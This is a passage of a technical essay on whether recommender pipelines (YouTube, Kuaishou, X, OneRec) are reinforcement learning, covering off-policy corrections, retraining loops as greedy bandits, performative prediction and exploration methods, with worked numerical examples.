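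REINFORCE normally learns from actions that the current policy chose. YouTube's logs came from earlier versions of the model and from other parts of the recommender, so they contained many examples of the videos those systems recommended most often. Suppose the old system showed video A 90% of the time, with an average reward of 0.2, and video B 10% of the time, with an average reward of 0.5. Over a hundred impressions, the total reward would be 18 for A and 5 for B. A model that simply learned from the rewarded examples would give A a probability of about 78%, although B has the higher average reward.

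The off-policy correction multiplies each example by the ratio

π(a | s) / β(a | s)

where π is the new policy's probability of choosing video *a* in state *s*, and β is the probability that the old systems would have chosen it. If the new policy starts at 50% for each video, A's examples get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and B's get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The totals become 10 for A and 25 for B, so training now favours B. Nobody had recorded β for the mixture of systems that produced the logs, so the team trained a second output of the same network to estimate it. Very large ratios make training unstable, and the team capped them.

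A further correction deals with the fact that YouTube shows many videos at once. Ordinary REINFORCE tries to find the single best video and eventually puts nearly all the probability on it, which is a poor way to fill a page. Chen and colleagues instead considered the chance that a video appears at least once if the policy draws K times:

1 − (1 − π)ᴷ

Training on this quantity multiplies each update by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. With K at 16, the multiplier is about 16 for a video with almost no probability, about 3.3 for one at 10%, and less than 0.001 for one at 50%. Once a video is likely to appear, raising its probability further barely increases the quantity, so training can shift probability to other good videos.

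The team tested both corrections in live experiments. The off-policy correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions that fell outside the uncorrected model's most-suggested videos. It did not significantly change viewing time, but it increased the number of videos viewed by 0.53%. Adding the top-K correction raised viewing time by 0.85% and slightly reduced the number of videos viewed. These gains are valuable on a platform of YouTube's size. However, the experiments compared versions of the same policy gradient model, so they don't measure the benefit of reinforcement learning over a supervised model.

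The paper's title refers to a "REINFORCE Recommender System", but the model trained with REINFORCE was one of several candidate generators. A separate ranking model scored the candidates from all of them and determined which videos people saw. Under the component view, this generator is reinforcement learning, and the labels for the other generators and the ranker depend on how each was trained.

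### Learning the weights that combine the scores

On X, people choose the weights for likes, replies and reports. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a reinforcement learning policy that has set similar weights at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Other models first predict how a user will react to each video. The policy's action is to choose a set of weights for combining these predictions, based on the user's history and current situation, and it never picks a video directly.

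Kuaishou wanted people to return sooner, so it trained the policy to minimise the total time between a user's sessions over many visits. A supervised ranker can't easily learn this, because a user may see hundreds of videos and no label shows how each one affected their next visit. Cai and colleagues report that the policy improved both retention and the number of daily users after Kuaishou launched it across the app.

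*Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar design that a Tencent team used on a short-video platform with hundreds of millions of users. The team kept a supervised model for predicting clicks, likes and shares, and trained a second model to combine its outputs. The second model learned offline from a fixed set of logs, and the team added some online exploration to find better weights than the logs contained. The decision process covered a single session, so training counted rewards from later in that session. Kuaishou's policy had a longer horizon, which extended to the user's next visits.

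In both systems, the reinforcement learning part sets only a short list of weights, but these can change the order of everything on the screen. Suppose video A scores 0.8 for predicted viewing and 0.1 for predicted comments, while video B scores 0.5 for each. If viewing has a weight of 1 and comments a weight of 0.5, A ranks first, with 0.85 to B's 0.75. If both weights are 1, B ranks first, with 1.0 to A's 0.9. The predictions haven't changed, so an engineer who inspected only the supervised model would find no reason for the new order.

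### OneRec and the disappearing stages

Component labels are harder to assign when a single model performs most of the pipeline's steps. Kuaishou's OneRec replaces most of the usual sequence with a model that generates recommendations roughly as a language model generates text. Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in the *OneRec Technical Report* that each video has a short code of several tokens, and that similar videos have similar codes. The model reads a representation of the user's history and generates the codes of videos to show.

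Its training has two main phases. In the first, the model learns to predict the videos in users' records, token by token, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. This is ordinary supervised learning on logged data. In the second, the model generates several possible recommendations for a user, and a separate reward model scores them. A variant of GRPO, a method often used to train language models on checked answers, makes the recommendations with above-average scores more likely.

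The reward model is a neural network that combines predictions of how the user would react. Most of the recommendations that OneRec learns from in this phase are never shown to users, so its reward comes largely from a supervised model's estimate of how they would react. A second version, which Kuaishou's engineers described later in 2025, adds rewards based on users' feedback on recommendations they had seen.

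"Trained partly by reinforcement learning" is a fair label for OneRec, but the objection that Samineni and colleagues raised about language models also applies, because the user responds only after the recommendation is complete. If the reward depends only on that recommendation, the second phase trains a contextual bandit. By the stricter standard, YouTube's older generator, which counted several hours of later viewing, fits the label better than OneRec's second phase, even though OneRec controls far more of the recommendation process.

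In the 2025 report, OneRec handled about a quarter of the requests on Kuaishou's main app and its lighter version, where time spent rose by 0.54% and 1.24% respectively. The older pipeline still handled the rest, so two people who opened the same app on the same day could get their videos from systems with different component labels.

### What the labels are good for

One advantage of component labels is that outsiders with access to the code can check them. If X's training code fits the ranker's predictions to logged actions, two people who read it should agree that the ranker is supervised, even if they disagree about whether the feed manipulates anyone. The weights in the configuration file are just as easy to confirm. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that the company wanted people to audit and criticise the ranking code.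 Such an audit can establish how X trained each component without an experiment on users or a theory of how their preferences change.

The labels also help engineers decide what to change. Suppose people complain that a feed shows too many posts designed to start arguments. If the cause is a large fixed weight on replies, an engineer can lower it, and the change applies from the next request. If the ranker overestimates how much people enjoy such posts, the engineer needs better training examples or has to train the model to predict something else. But if a reinforcement learning policy sets the weights and has learned to promote these posts because arguments bring people back sooner, the reward will still favor them even when predictions are more accurate, so the engineer has to change the reward or limit the weights the policy can choose.

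A mistaken label can lead people to look for a problem in the wrong component. Someone who heard that YouTube used reinforcement learning might look for the cause of a bad recommendation in the policy gradient, even if the generator had suggested a hundred reasonable videos and the ranker had picked the worst one. Similarly, if people heard that Kuaishou's ranking models were supervised, they might look only at those models and miss the policy that combines their scores.

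But a reinforcement learning component may determine little of what people see. One way to estimate its influence is to count the impressions it supplied. X's code makes this possible for retrieval because, as Bessi notes, it tags posts with the version of Phoenix retrieval that found them. The count can overstate the component's importance, though. If two generators both suggest a popular video, removing one might leave the feed unchanged. A better test would be to run the pipeline with and without the component and compare the feeds, preferably for long enough to see whether users behave differently.

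A component's size is also a poor guide to how much it affects the feed. X's bandit mode, if switched on, would choose at most one of the roughly 35 posts in a feed, or about 3%, and only from small accounts. A policy that sets the weights, like Kuaishou's, chooses only a few numbers but can affect every position. YouTube's generator fell between these two, because it could propose videos that no other part would have found but could not make the ranker show them. All three designs contain a reinforcement learning component, so that description does little to distinguish them.

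The component view also depends on how engineers divide the system into parts. X keeps its predictions separate from its hand-set weights, so the predictions get a supervised label and the weights get none. If the company trained a single network to reproduce the weighted sum, users would see nearly the same feed, but the hand-set weights would no longer be a separate component. OneRec trains a single model in two phases, each with a different label.

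A pipeline may also include language models that were trained with reinforcement learning for other purposes. X uses Grok to help classify posts by topic and detect spam, and xAI has trained its recent Grok chat models partly with reinforcement learning. If one of those models labels posts for the feed, a strict list of components would include a reinforcement learner. But its training rewarded good answers to questions, not keeping people on X. The label would be accurate, but a regulator or a worried parent could learn nothing from it about the feed's aims. A useful component label therefore states both the reward and the method used to maximise it.

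Finally, the label can depend on a setting that is easy to change. With the August defaults, X's feed uses supervised models, unsupervised clusters and hand-written rules. Turning on the bandit mode would add reinforcement learning by the wider definition, although at least 34 of the 35 posts could stay the same. The walkthrough of the August code found other unused parts, including a complete alternative scoring method that X had tested but left off.

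The published defaults don't fully show what was running either. Antipov notes that some settings for the lift depend on experimental groups, so different users may get different versions at the same time. A component label is therefore precise only if it specifies the configuration. "X's feed used a bandit" could be true for one group of users on one day and false for everyone else, even though the same supervised model scores most of the posts for all of them.

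## Retraining on the system's own data: the case for labelling the whole loop

Component labels describe how a company trained each version of a ranker, but not how one version leads to the next. On the whole-loop view, the closed loop that links these versions can be reinforcement learning even if no single part of the pipeline is. Judging that claim requires an exact description of the pipeline policy, which is what changes from one round to the next.

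### The pipeline policy as a formula

Let *s* be the situation when a request arrives, and let *C* be a set of candidates that the generators might return. The probability that the pipeline shows item *a* is

π(a | s) = Σ p(C | s) × q(a | C, s)

where the sum runs over all possible candidate sets. Here p(C | s) is the chance that the generators return the set *C*, and q(a | C, s) is the chance that the ranker and the re-ranking rules then pick *a* from it. Gupta, Liao and de Rijke (2025), in *Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, give this formula for a generator followed by a ranker. Hand-written rules fit into q without changing its form.

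Suppose the generators return posts A and B on 60% of requests and posts A and C on the other 40%, because one generator samples trending posts at random. From the first set, the ranker and rules pick A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. From the second set, they always pick A. The pipeline then shows A with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46, B with probability 0.54, and C never. A fourth post that no generator returns also has probability zero, even if the ranker would have scored it highest.

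These zeros affect learning, because the log contains reactions only to items that the whole pipeline can show. *CASP* (2026), a paper on choosing a new pipeline from an old one's logs, points out that a generator can withhold the items that would have made a policy valuable. The ranker's training data therefore depend partly on choices that the ranker did not make. Replacing the generator also causes trouble, because the ranker must then score sets of items unlike those it learned from. As a remedy, Gupta and colleagues tested training the two stages together. On a partly simulated benchmark, with a million logged interactions and 500 candidates per request, this gave a ranking-quality score of 0.504, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.489 for training them separately.

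A recommender can learn poorly as a whole even when each stage uses a good learning method. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems*, studied LinUCB, a bandit method that explores nearly as well as possible when a single stage makes the choice. In a two-stage recommender, its regret (the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best item) can grow in proportion to the number of requests, which means the system keeps losing reward at the same rate. If bandit components can form a pipeline that fails as a bandit, components not labelled as bandits might also form a pipeline that behaves like one.

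### From refitting to a greedy bandit

The argument for this needs only a reward predictor and a log. Write f(s, a) for the predicted reward of showing item *a* in situation *s*. The log contains records (sᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ) of past situations, the items shown and the rewards that followed. The company repeats four steps:

1. Fit f to the log by making the sum of (f(sᵢ, aᵢ) − rᵢ)² as small as possible.
2. For each new request, show the item with the highest f(s, a).
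3. Record the situation, the item and the reward.
4. Add the new records to the log and go back to step 1.

Step 1 is ordinary supervised learning, but the four steps together describe a greedy contextual bandit. The textbook version updates its estimates after every impression, whereas the company updates them only when it retrains.

Research on bandits treats this combination as standard. *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice* (2024) derives it for decisions with no later consequences, where the best policy is found by estimating each item's expected reward with a regression and picking the item with the highest estimate. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that such solutions are so common online that most applications don't call them contextual bandits. Sculley and colleagues observed that engineers at Google commonly used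 supervised algorithms where a bandit algorithm would have been correct in theory, because bandit algorithms don't necessarily cope with so many possible actions.

The same steps also follow from fitted Q-iteration, a way of doing Q-learning with an ordinary regression model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out the procedure. It starts with an estimate Q₀ of zero everywhere. For each record of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, it computes a target

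y = r + γ max Qₖ(s′, a′)

and then fits the next estimate, Qₖ₊₁, to these targets. With the discount factor γ at 0, the target is just r, and the procedure becomes step 1 of the company's cycle. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, makes this reduction explicit for contextual bandits. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), value learning differs from ordinary supervised learning because its targets come from the program's own estimates and move as those estimates change. With γ at 0, that difference disappears.

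One could object that fitted Q-iteration repeats its regression on a single batch of data, whereas the repetition that matters in a feed is the collection of new data between fits. With γ at 0, a second regression on the same batch gives the same answer as the first. So the comparison with Q-learning describes each retraining but not the sequence of retrainings. The case for labelling the whole system reinforcement learning rests on the comparison with a bandit, which does describe that sequence.

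That comparison holds only under certain conditions, and real feeds break several of them.

| Condition | How a feed can break it | What the loop becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts the reward of showing an item | It predicts which item comes next in a user's history | Imitation of earlier choices |
| The pipeline shows the item with the highest predicted reward | Exploration or hand-set multipliers change the order, or the generator drops the item | A bandit that is not greedy, or is greedy only among the candidates |
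| Each refit uses reactions to the loop's own choices | Engineers train the model once and leave it | Ordinary supervised learning |
| The reward covers only the immediate reaction | It includes whether the person returns next week | A learner that counts some later reward |
| An item's reward does not depend on its neighbours | A funny clip makes the next post seem dull | A bandit that should choose whole pages |

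X's feed shows how the first two conditions work in practice. Its ranker predicts dozens of actions instead of a single reward, but its score is still an estimate of expected reward if the reward uses the same weights, because the expected value of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the expected values. However, the multipliers applied to that score can stop the pipeline from being greedy for that reward. A stranger's post with an estimated reward of 0.050 drops to 0.0375 after the 0.75 multiplier and ranks below a followed account's post with 0.040. An analyst could restore the equivalence by building the multipliers into the reward, but almost any fixed ranking is greedy for some reward invented afterwards.

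The third condition separates a deployed predictor from a loop. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize* (2024) makes the same distinction, between a model that stays fixed after training and a contextual bandit, which updates its model as data arrive. The fourth condition can fail unintentionally. If engineers add "came back within a week" to the labels, the model estimates the later reward that followed each item under the old pipeline. Picking the item with the highest estimate is then a step of full reinforcement learning, even though the training code still contains only a regression.

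### An unlucky start

A retraining loop can get stuck just as a greedy bandit can. Suppose a feed can show item A or item B. People like A on 10% of impressions and B on 12%, so B is better. The company shows each item 100 times to start the log. A gets 10 likes, but B gets only 8. With 100 impressions, B gets 8 or fewer likes about one time in seven.

| Records in the log | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Item shown next |
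|---|---|---|---|
| 100 views of each item | 10 / 100 = 0.10 | 8 / 100 = 0.08 | A |
| After 10,000 more views | 1,010 / 10,100 = 0.10 | 8 / 100 = 0.08 | A |
| After another 10,000 | 2,010 / 20,100 = 0.10 | 8 / 100 = 0.08 | A |

The first ranker scores A above B, so the next 10,000 impressions all go to A. About 1,000 of them bring likes, which leaves A's estimate at 0.10, while B's estimate still rests on the same hundred impressions. After those 10,000 impressions, the loop would show B again only if A's estimate fell more than six standard deviations below A's true rate. In effect, the loop shows A forever and loses about 200 likes per 10,000 impressions.

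The company's usual checks would not reveal the mistake. If engineers test the ranker on the latest day's log, its predicted like rate of 10% matches the actual rate. The log contains no impressions of B, so the result would be the same for any estimate of B below 0.10. Each retraining makes the company more certain about A without reducing its uncertainty about B.

The loop does correct overestimates. If A had started with 15 likes in 100 views, the loop would have shown A often, and its estimate would have fallen towards 0.10. That might have put it below B's estimate, and the loop would then have shown B. Items that the ranker underrates don't get the impressions needed to correct their estimates. Giving B even a small share of exploration traffic would remove this asymmetry.

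Jiang puts the requirement into a formula for learning a policy from logged bandit data. Suppose the old system gave every item at least a 1 in M chance of appearing in every situation, and suppose the model can represent the true rewards. If the fitted model's average squared error exceeds the lowest achievable by at most *e*, the expected reward of acting greedily on it falls short of the best possible by no more than

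2√(M × e)

If *e* is one in a million and M is 20, so that every item gets at least 5% of the views, the shortfall is at most 0.009 likes per impression. If M is 10,000, the shortfall could be as large as 0.2, which guarantees nothing when like rates are near 0.1. In the loop that always shows A, B has zero probability of being shown, so M is infinite and there is no guarantee.

It is less certain how often real feeds get stuck. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that in some problems the greedy method has a fixed, positive probability of staying permanently on a "decoy", an inferior option that the method wrongly ranks best and whose results never correct the error. A is such a decoy. But *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) derives lower bounds on the probability that a greedy contextual bandit succeeds. Users differ, so a ranker that prefers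 A for most people may still show B to some and learn from their responses. A large model also estimates B's appeal partly from similar items, which can raise a low estimate for B or, if those items did badly, lower it further. The example therefore proves that retraining can preserve an error indefinitely, but it does not show how many errors in a feed last that long.

### The whole-loop position

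Interconnects' *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021), an essay by the researcher Nathan Lambert, argues for looking at the cycle as a whole. Lambert compares the loop students learn about, in which an agent acts, gathers data and updates its policy before acting again, with the loop companies run. In a company, a deployed model serves many users, the company collects new data, and hours, days or weeks later it trains and deploys a new model. He calls this second loop an "Applied ML Reduction to RL".

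One of his examples is a subscription service that tunes the subject lines of its emails to stop people from cancelling. Suppose the model adds emojis because they work on subscribers who are about to leave. The emojis might annoy the most loyal subscribers, but the old data couldn't have shown this because those subscribers had only received plain emails. The company finds out only from reactions to the new emails, as a reinforcement learner does from the results of its own actions.

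Lambert also describes limits of the comparison. A long delay between updates gives the current model more time to shape the data for the next one. People's interests also change for reasons outside the system, while a simulated game stays the same. He compares a company's store of training data to a replay buffer, the memory of recent experience that many reinforcement learning programs train on. If the buffer is too short, the program forgets things it still needs, and if it is too long, the program trains on outdated data. In the example with A and B, a short buffer would delete B's only hundred impressions, so the ranker would have to estimate B's appeal from its features.

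His earlier essay *Recommender systems*, in Towards Data Science, describes recommendation as a slowly updated form of batch reinforcement learning, but adds that engineers, not a reinforcement learning agent, decide on the updates. Sometimes the loop updates automatically because a scheduled job refits the ranker and deploys it without review. If a team debates which data to use and whether to release each version, some of the learning happens in the team, and the four-step cycle describes only part of the learning.

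Gilbert and colleagues make a more cautious version of the argument in their work on documenting learning systems. They ask about a system's actions, its objective and its adaptation to new data. A click predictor in a research paper has none of the three in the relevant sense. Once a company uses the predictor to choose posts, aims for some measure of success and retrains it on the results, the resulting system has all three. So they list "repeated retraining" as a class of learning algorithm alongside established kinds of reinforcement learning. They claim only that the concerns of reinforcement learning become relevant to such systems, not that the systems pursue long-term reward.

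Lambert's text is also milder than his title, suggesting only that studying reinforcement learning may make it easier to diagnose the long-term effects of systems people use. Both arguments support treating a retrained feed as a learner that creates its own data. By the five criteria, the simple retraining loop matches a greedy bandit, as long as nobody has to approve its updates. It therefore counts as reinforcement learning if a greedy bandit does. Definitions that require foresight or exploration exclude both.

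### Where repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) explains the same cycle without starting from reinforcement learning. It studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default might charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Recommendations are among the paper's examples, since a model's suggestions affect what people later buy and rate.

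Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when a company deploys that model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on an example Z. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

This process stops changing the model when it reaches a performatively stable point, θₛ:

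θₛ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₛ)

A performatively optimal model, θₒ, is one that does best on the data it causes itself:

θₒ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

The definitions differ only in the argument of D. The definition of the stable point compares models on fixed data, whereas that of the optimal point evaluates each model on the data it would produce and so accounts for the model's influence.

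To apply the paper's biased-coin example to a feed, suppose there are two equally common kinds of video, and the model predicts a click rate of 50% plus θ for the first and 50% minus θ for the second. Without the model's influence, the true rates are 70% and 30%. But the feed gives videos with higher predictions better positions, which raises the first kind's click rate by a fifth of θ and lowers the second's by the same amount.

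The first model predicts 70% for the first kind. Once the company deploys it, the rate rises to 74%. The next model predicts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. After a few more rounds, both the prediction and the rate settle at the stable point, 75%. The optimal model predicts about 83% and causes a rate of about 77%. Its prediction is more than six points too high, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point. The error is lower because the optimal model pushes click rates further from 50%, which makes individual clicks easier to predict.

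A system that reached this optimum would have gained accuracy by making people more predictable, as Russell fears click-maximising algorithms do. Plain retraining doesn't lead to the optimum. Even if the company happened to deploy the optimal model, the next refit would predict 77%, the one after that about 75.3%, and the loop would drift back to 75%. This is because each refit is fitted to the latest click rates, without comparing them with the rates another model would have caused. Any pressure towards the optimum has to come from elsewhere, such as an outer loop that selects models by their results.

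Repeated retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges quickly to a single stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If the data respond more strongly, the model's predictions can swing back and forth. For example, if an app predicts traffic on a road, drivers stay away and the road is clear. Retrained on that data, the app predicts a clear road, drivers return, and the next version predicts traffic again. In a simulation with about 18,000 loan records, applicants adjusted features such as their number of credit lines to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the adjustments were small and failed to converge when they were large.

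Under somewhat different conditions, the authors also prove that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to the strength of the model's influence, so the two are close when that influence is weak. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that stable models can be far from optimal, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there may be several stable points.

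The feed with items A and B has at least two stable points. A ranker that estimates A at 0.10 and B at 0.08 shows only A, while one that estimates A at 0.10 and B at 0.12 shows only B. In both cases, the resulting data give no reason to change either estimate. Which stable point the loop reaches depends on chance at the start. The convergence theorem doesn't apply because a small change in B's estimate can switch every impression from one item to the other, and because data about A alone can't determine an estimate for B.

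Whether B is "optimal" here depends on the loss. A feed that shows only A has a lower squared prediction error (0.090 against 0.106), because A is liked less often and rarer likes are easier to predict. A feed of posts that nobody likes would have zero error. B is optimal only if the loss measures lost reward instead of prediction error. In a retraining loop, the fitting step reduces prediction error and the serving step picks the item with the highest predicted reward, but no step searches for the model that would bring the most reward once deployed.

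In principle, a reinforcement learner searches for what performative prediction calls an optimal point, with lost reward as the loss, while a retraining loop aims only to fit the data from its last deployment. This difference is the best argument against calling the loop reinforcement learning.

Perdomo and colleagues say that any performative prediction problem can be written as a reinforcement learning or contextual bandit problem, though they think the broad framework obscures what makes their problem tractable. They also suggest treating repeated retraining as off-policy learning from batches of data. Many accepted reinforcement learning methods also learn in batches and may settle on a poor policy, so neither trait rules out the label.

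Their theory also leaves out users' memory of what they have seen, which matters in a feed. It assumes that a model causes the same data whenever a company deploys it, but users may react differently to the same model after a year of outrage than they would have a year earlier. A loop that refits click rates ignores such effects, as any contextual bandit does. The label "greedy, myopic bandit" is therefore more informative than "supervised learning" or "reinforcement learning" alone. It supports claims that errors can reinforce themselves, but not claims that the system plans changes in its users.

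### Reinforcement learning as a description

Even the people who build a recommender can describe it in terms of both reinforcement learning and supervised learning. In *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters*, Khrylchenko, Matveev and colleagues (2026) describe a model that engineers at Yandex, a Russian technology company, developed for a music platform with millions of users. They call the recommender an agent, each recommended track an action, the user's history and context the state, and the older recommenders that produced the training data the "logging policy". But they state that their training is "fully offline and supervised" and that reinforcement learning is only a way of thinking about the problem.

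The vocabulary of reinforcement learning influenced the design. The model learns two tasks from the same records. Predicting the next item in a person's history teaches it partly to imitate earlier recommenders and partly to follow what people look for on their own. Predicting whether the person will like, skip or finish a track teaches it how people respond. In live tests, a version with 126 million parameters increased total listening time by 2.26% and the likelihood of a like by 6.37%. It achieved these gains without reinforcement learning in training, so describing a system as an agent with a policy does not establish how it was trained.

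The two tasks would also behave differently in a closed loop. If an old system showed track A 90% of the time and track B 10%, a model trained only to imitate it would learn those proportions, reproduce them, and learn them again at the next retraining, whichever track people preferred. A later ranker can choose greedily only if it has predictions of people's responses. The equivalence with a bandit therefore depends on what engineers train the model to predict and which outputs the pipeline uses to choose items.

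### Simulated feedback loops

Companies rarely publish what repeated retraining does to a feed over years, so researchers simulate it. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They tested eight recommenders, none of which used reinforcement learning. They simulated 24 months and retrained the recommender at the end of each month on the simulated users' choices.

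Each time a simulated person chose an item, they took it from the recommender's top 20 with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose on their own. The team set this rate to 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1 and ran each configuration five times. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item sells equally well and close to 1 if a few items account for nearly all sales.

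On the Amazon data, following recommendations usually concentrated sales. The largest change came with the SpectralCF recommender, where the coefficient across all customers rose from 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. In one comparison, coffee had 36% more purchases at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while purchases of other items in the sample fell by up to 86%. On Last.fm the changes were much smaller. A simpler method that recommends items similar to a person's earlier choices shifted some demand towards less popular items on both datasets. So a loop made entirely of conventional recommenders can concentrate demand strongly, but whether it does depends on the recommender and the catalogue.

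The study also found that each person's consumption became less varied over the 24 months at every adoption rate, including zero, at which nobody follows the recommender and retraining can't affect what people choose. The study attributes this narrowing to the feedback loop, but some of it must come from how the simulation models independent choice, with 40% of a person's options drawn from their past favourites and another 40% from items that are popular overall. The comparison between adoption rates is better evidence about recommenders, although it can't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of recommending at all, because every simulation retrained monthly.

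*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) reports a harsher simulation of recommenders that use large language models, in which users' reactions were almost entirely removed. The main setting assumed that people consumed every recommended item, and those items were added to the training data over five rounds of retraining. Recommendations moved further towards popular items from round to round. With film ratings as the starting data, the distance between two groups of users in one model's internal representation grew from 3.73 to 9.29. A conventional recommender in the same loop showed little or no such separation. *EchoTrace* describes the setting as a stress test, not a realistic picture of a platform.

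This simulated system counts each of its own recommendations as a success, so it has no independent reward to learn from when a choice is bad. It isn't a bandit, even a greedy one, and it doesn't meet even the loose definitions of reinforcement learning. Its recommendations still drift, so a real feed's growing concentration on popular items is weak evidence about what kind of learner produced it.

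## How much traffic is used for exploration, and at which stage

A retraining loop can keep recommending a worse item because users never see the better one. A company can correct this with exploration traffic, the share of impressions it uses to learn about items its current model would not have chosen. The correction is faster or slower depending on the amount of traffic and how the system allocates it. It also has to happen at the right stage, because an item reaches the screen only if every stage selects it.

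### How long one correction takes

Suppose people like an item on 12% of impressions, but the ranker's estimate is so low that it never picks the item. The feed has 10,000 impressions a day, and the company gives 1% of them to this item, so it gets 100 views a day. By chance, the like rate in the log will differ from the true one. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference after *n* views:

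√(0.12 × 0.88 / n)

Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 0.1056 / 0.0001 = 1,056 views, or about 11 days. The observed rate will then lie between 0.10 and 0.14 about 95% of the time, which is nearly always enough to rank the item above one with a 10% like rate. Retraining every hour would not make these views arrive sooner.

The 11 days is the time needed to collect reliable evidence from exploration traffic alone. A ranker that retrains often may switch to the item sooner, on weaker evidence. One good day could push the item's estimate above its rival's, and the ranker would then give the item most of the traffic and soon have enough data to estimate its true rate accurately.

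| Share of traffic given to the item | Views per day | Days until 1,056 views |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 106 |
| 1% | 100 | 11 |
| 5% | 500 | 2 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1 |

These figures assume that one item gets all the exploration traffic. If 1,000 new items shared the 100 daily views equally, each would get one view every ten days and take about 29 years to reach 1,056 views. Large platforms have far more traffic, but also far more new items. Gudmundsson and colleagues say that Pinterest cannot explore every new post, so it first selects the most promising ones by combining a model's prediction for each post with the reactions so far. A post leaves the exploration pool once it has collected enough positive reactions, or once even an optimistic estimate of its engagement rate is too low.

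### Random impressions, uncertainty and lifts

Random impressions are the simplest kind of exploration. Because the probability of showing each item is known, engineers can later reweight the log to estimate how a different policy would have performed. But most random impressions go to items that few people want.

*From Waste to Discovery* (2026) compares two ways of adding discovery items to the feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. Taobao's system returns items to the candidate pool if the ranker scored them highly but they never reached the screen. This increased the number of new categories that users discovered by 3.47%. Inserting discovery items at random produced no significant benefit, and engagement tended slightly downwards.

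Taobao's method gives users more variety, but it would not help an item whose score is too low, because it only recycles items with high scores. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes user exploration, which introduces people to new interests, from item exploration, which gives new and little-seen items a chance. Correcting a ranker's underestimates requires item exploration.

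Other methods explore where the system knows least. An upper confidence bound method, or UCB, adds a bonus to each item's estimate and picks the item with the highest total. In its simpler version, Pinterest calculates the bonus from the number of impressions:

bonus = α / √(1 + β × impressions)

Here α sets the size of the bonus and β sets how fast it shrinks. With α at 0.06 and β at 0.01, a familiar item with an estimate of 0.10 and 10,100 impressions gets a bonus of about 0.006, for a total of 0.106. A new item with 8 likes from 100 impressions has an estimate of 0.08, but its bonus of 0.042 brings its total to 0.122, so the feed shows the new item.

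If the new item's estimate stays the same until the next retraining, the item stays ahead until it has about 435 impressions. In a feed with 10,000 impressions a day, that takes less than an hour, because the bonus puts the item first on every request instead of on 1% of them. If its true like rate is 12%, its logged rate will be about 11% by then, and the next ranker will rank it ahead even without a bonus. If its true rate is 8%, the feed will have received about seven fewer likes because of the test. Pinterest counts impressions in real time, so the bonus can shrink before the ranker is retrained.

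Thompson sampling, the method in X's bandit mode, also favours uncertain items. Su and colleagues added it to the ranker of a short-video platform with billions of users. The last layer of the ranker's neural network represents each user-video pair as 128 numbers. A linear regression on these numbers measures the uncertainty, which is high for pairs unlike those in the training data. For each video, the system then draws a random score around the network's usual prediction, with a wider spread when the uncertainty is higher, and ranks the videos by these scores. Uncertainty was higher for newer and less popular videos, and almost unrelated to how active the user was.

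These methods can also explore too much. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that large systems update their estimates in batches every few hours, and warns of systematic over-exploration of weak items. Suppose a system treats every like rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible for a new item. If established items have rates near 0.10, the rate drawn for the new item will exceed the rate drawn for any one of them about 90% of the time until the next batch of data arrives.

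Rule-based lifts raise the scores of items that meet a fixed condition, such as being less than a week old. X's lift for low-exposure posts is one example. A lift does not depend on what the system has learned about an item, so it may keep promoting an item that users have already rejected.

Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Loop*, compared a lift, which multiplied the scores of recent releases by a fixed factor, with uncertainty-based methods on the home page of YouTube Music. Each version ran for two weeks with millions of daily visitors. With the lift, impressions of new releases jumped at first, then fell sharply and returned to normal within a few days. Engagement with new releases did not change significantly, and overall engagement with the home page fell by 0.28%.

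According to Ranganathan and colleagues, the ranker retrained on the extra impressions, which had a low click rate, and then partly undid the lift. So the lift gave the ranker new data, but the data counted against the lifted items. The home page also has hand-written rules that demote items with many impressions, and these rules react faster than the ranker. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the reversal came from learning.

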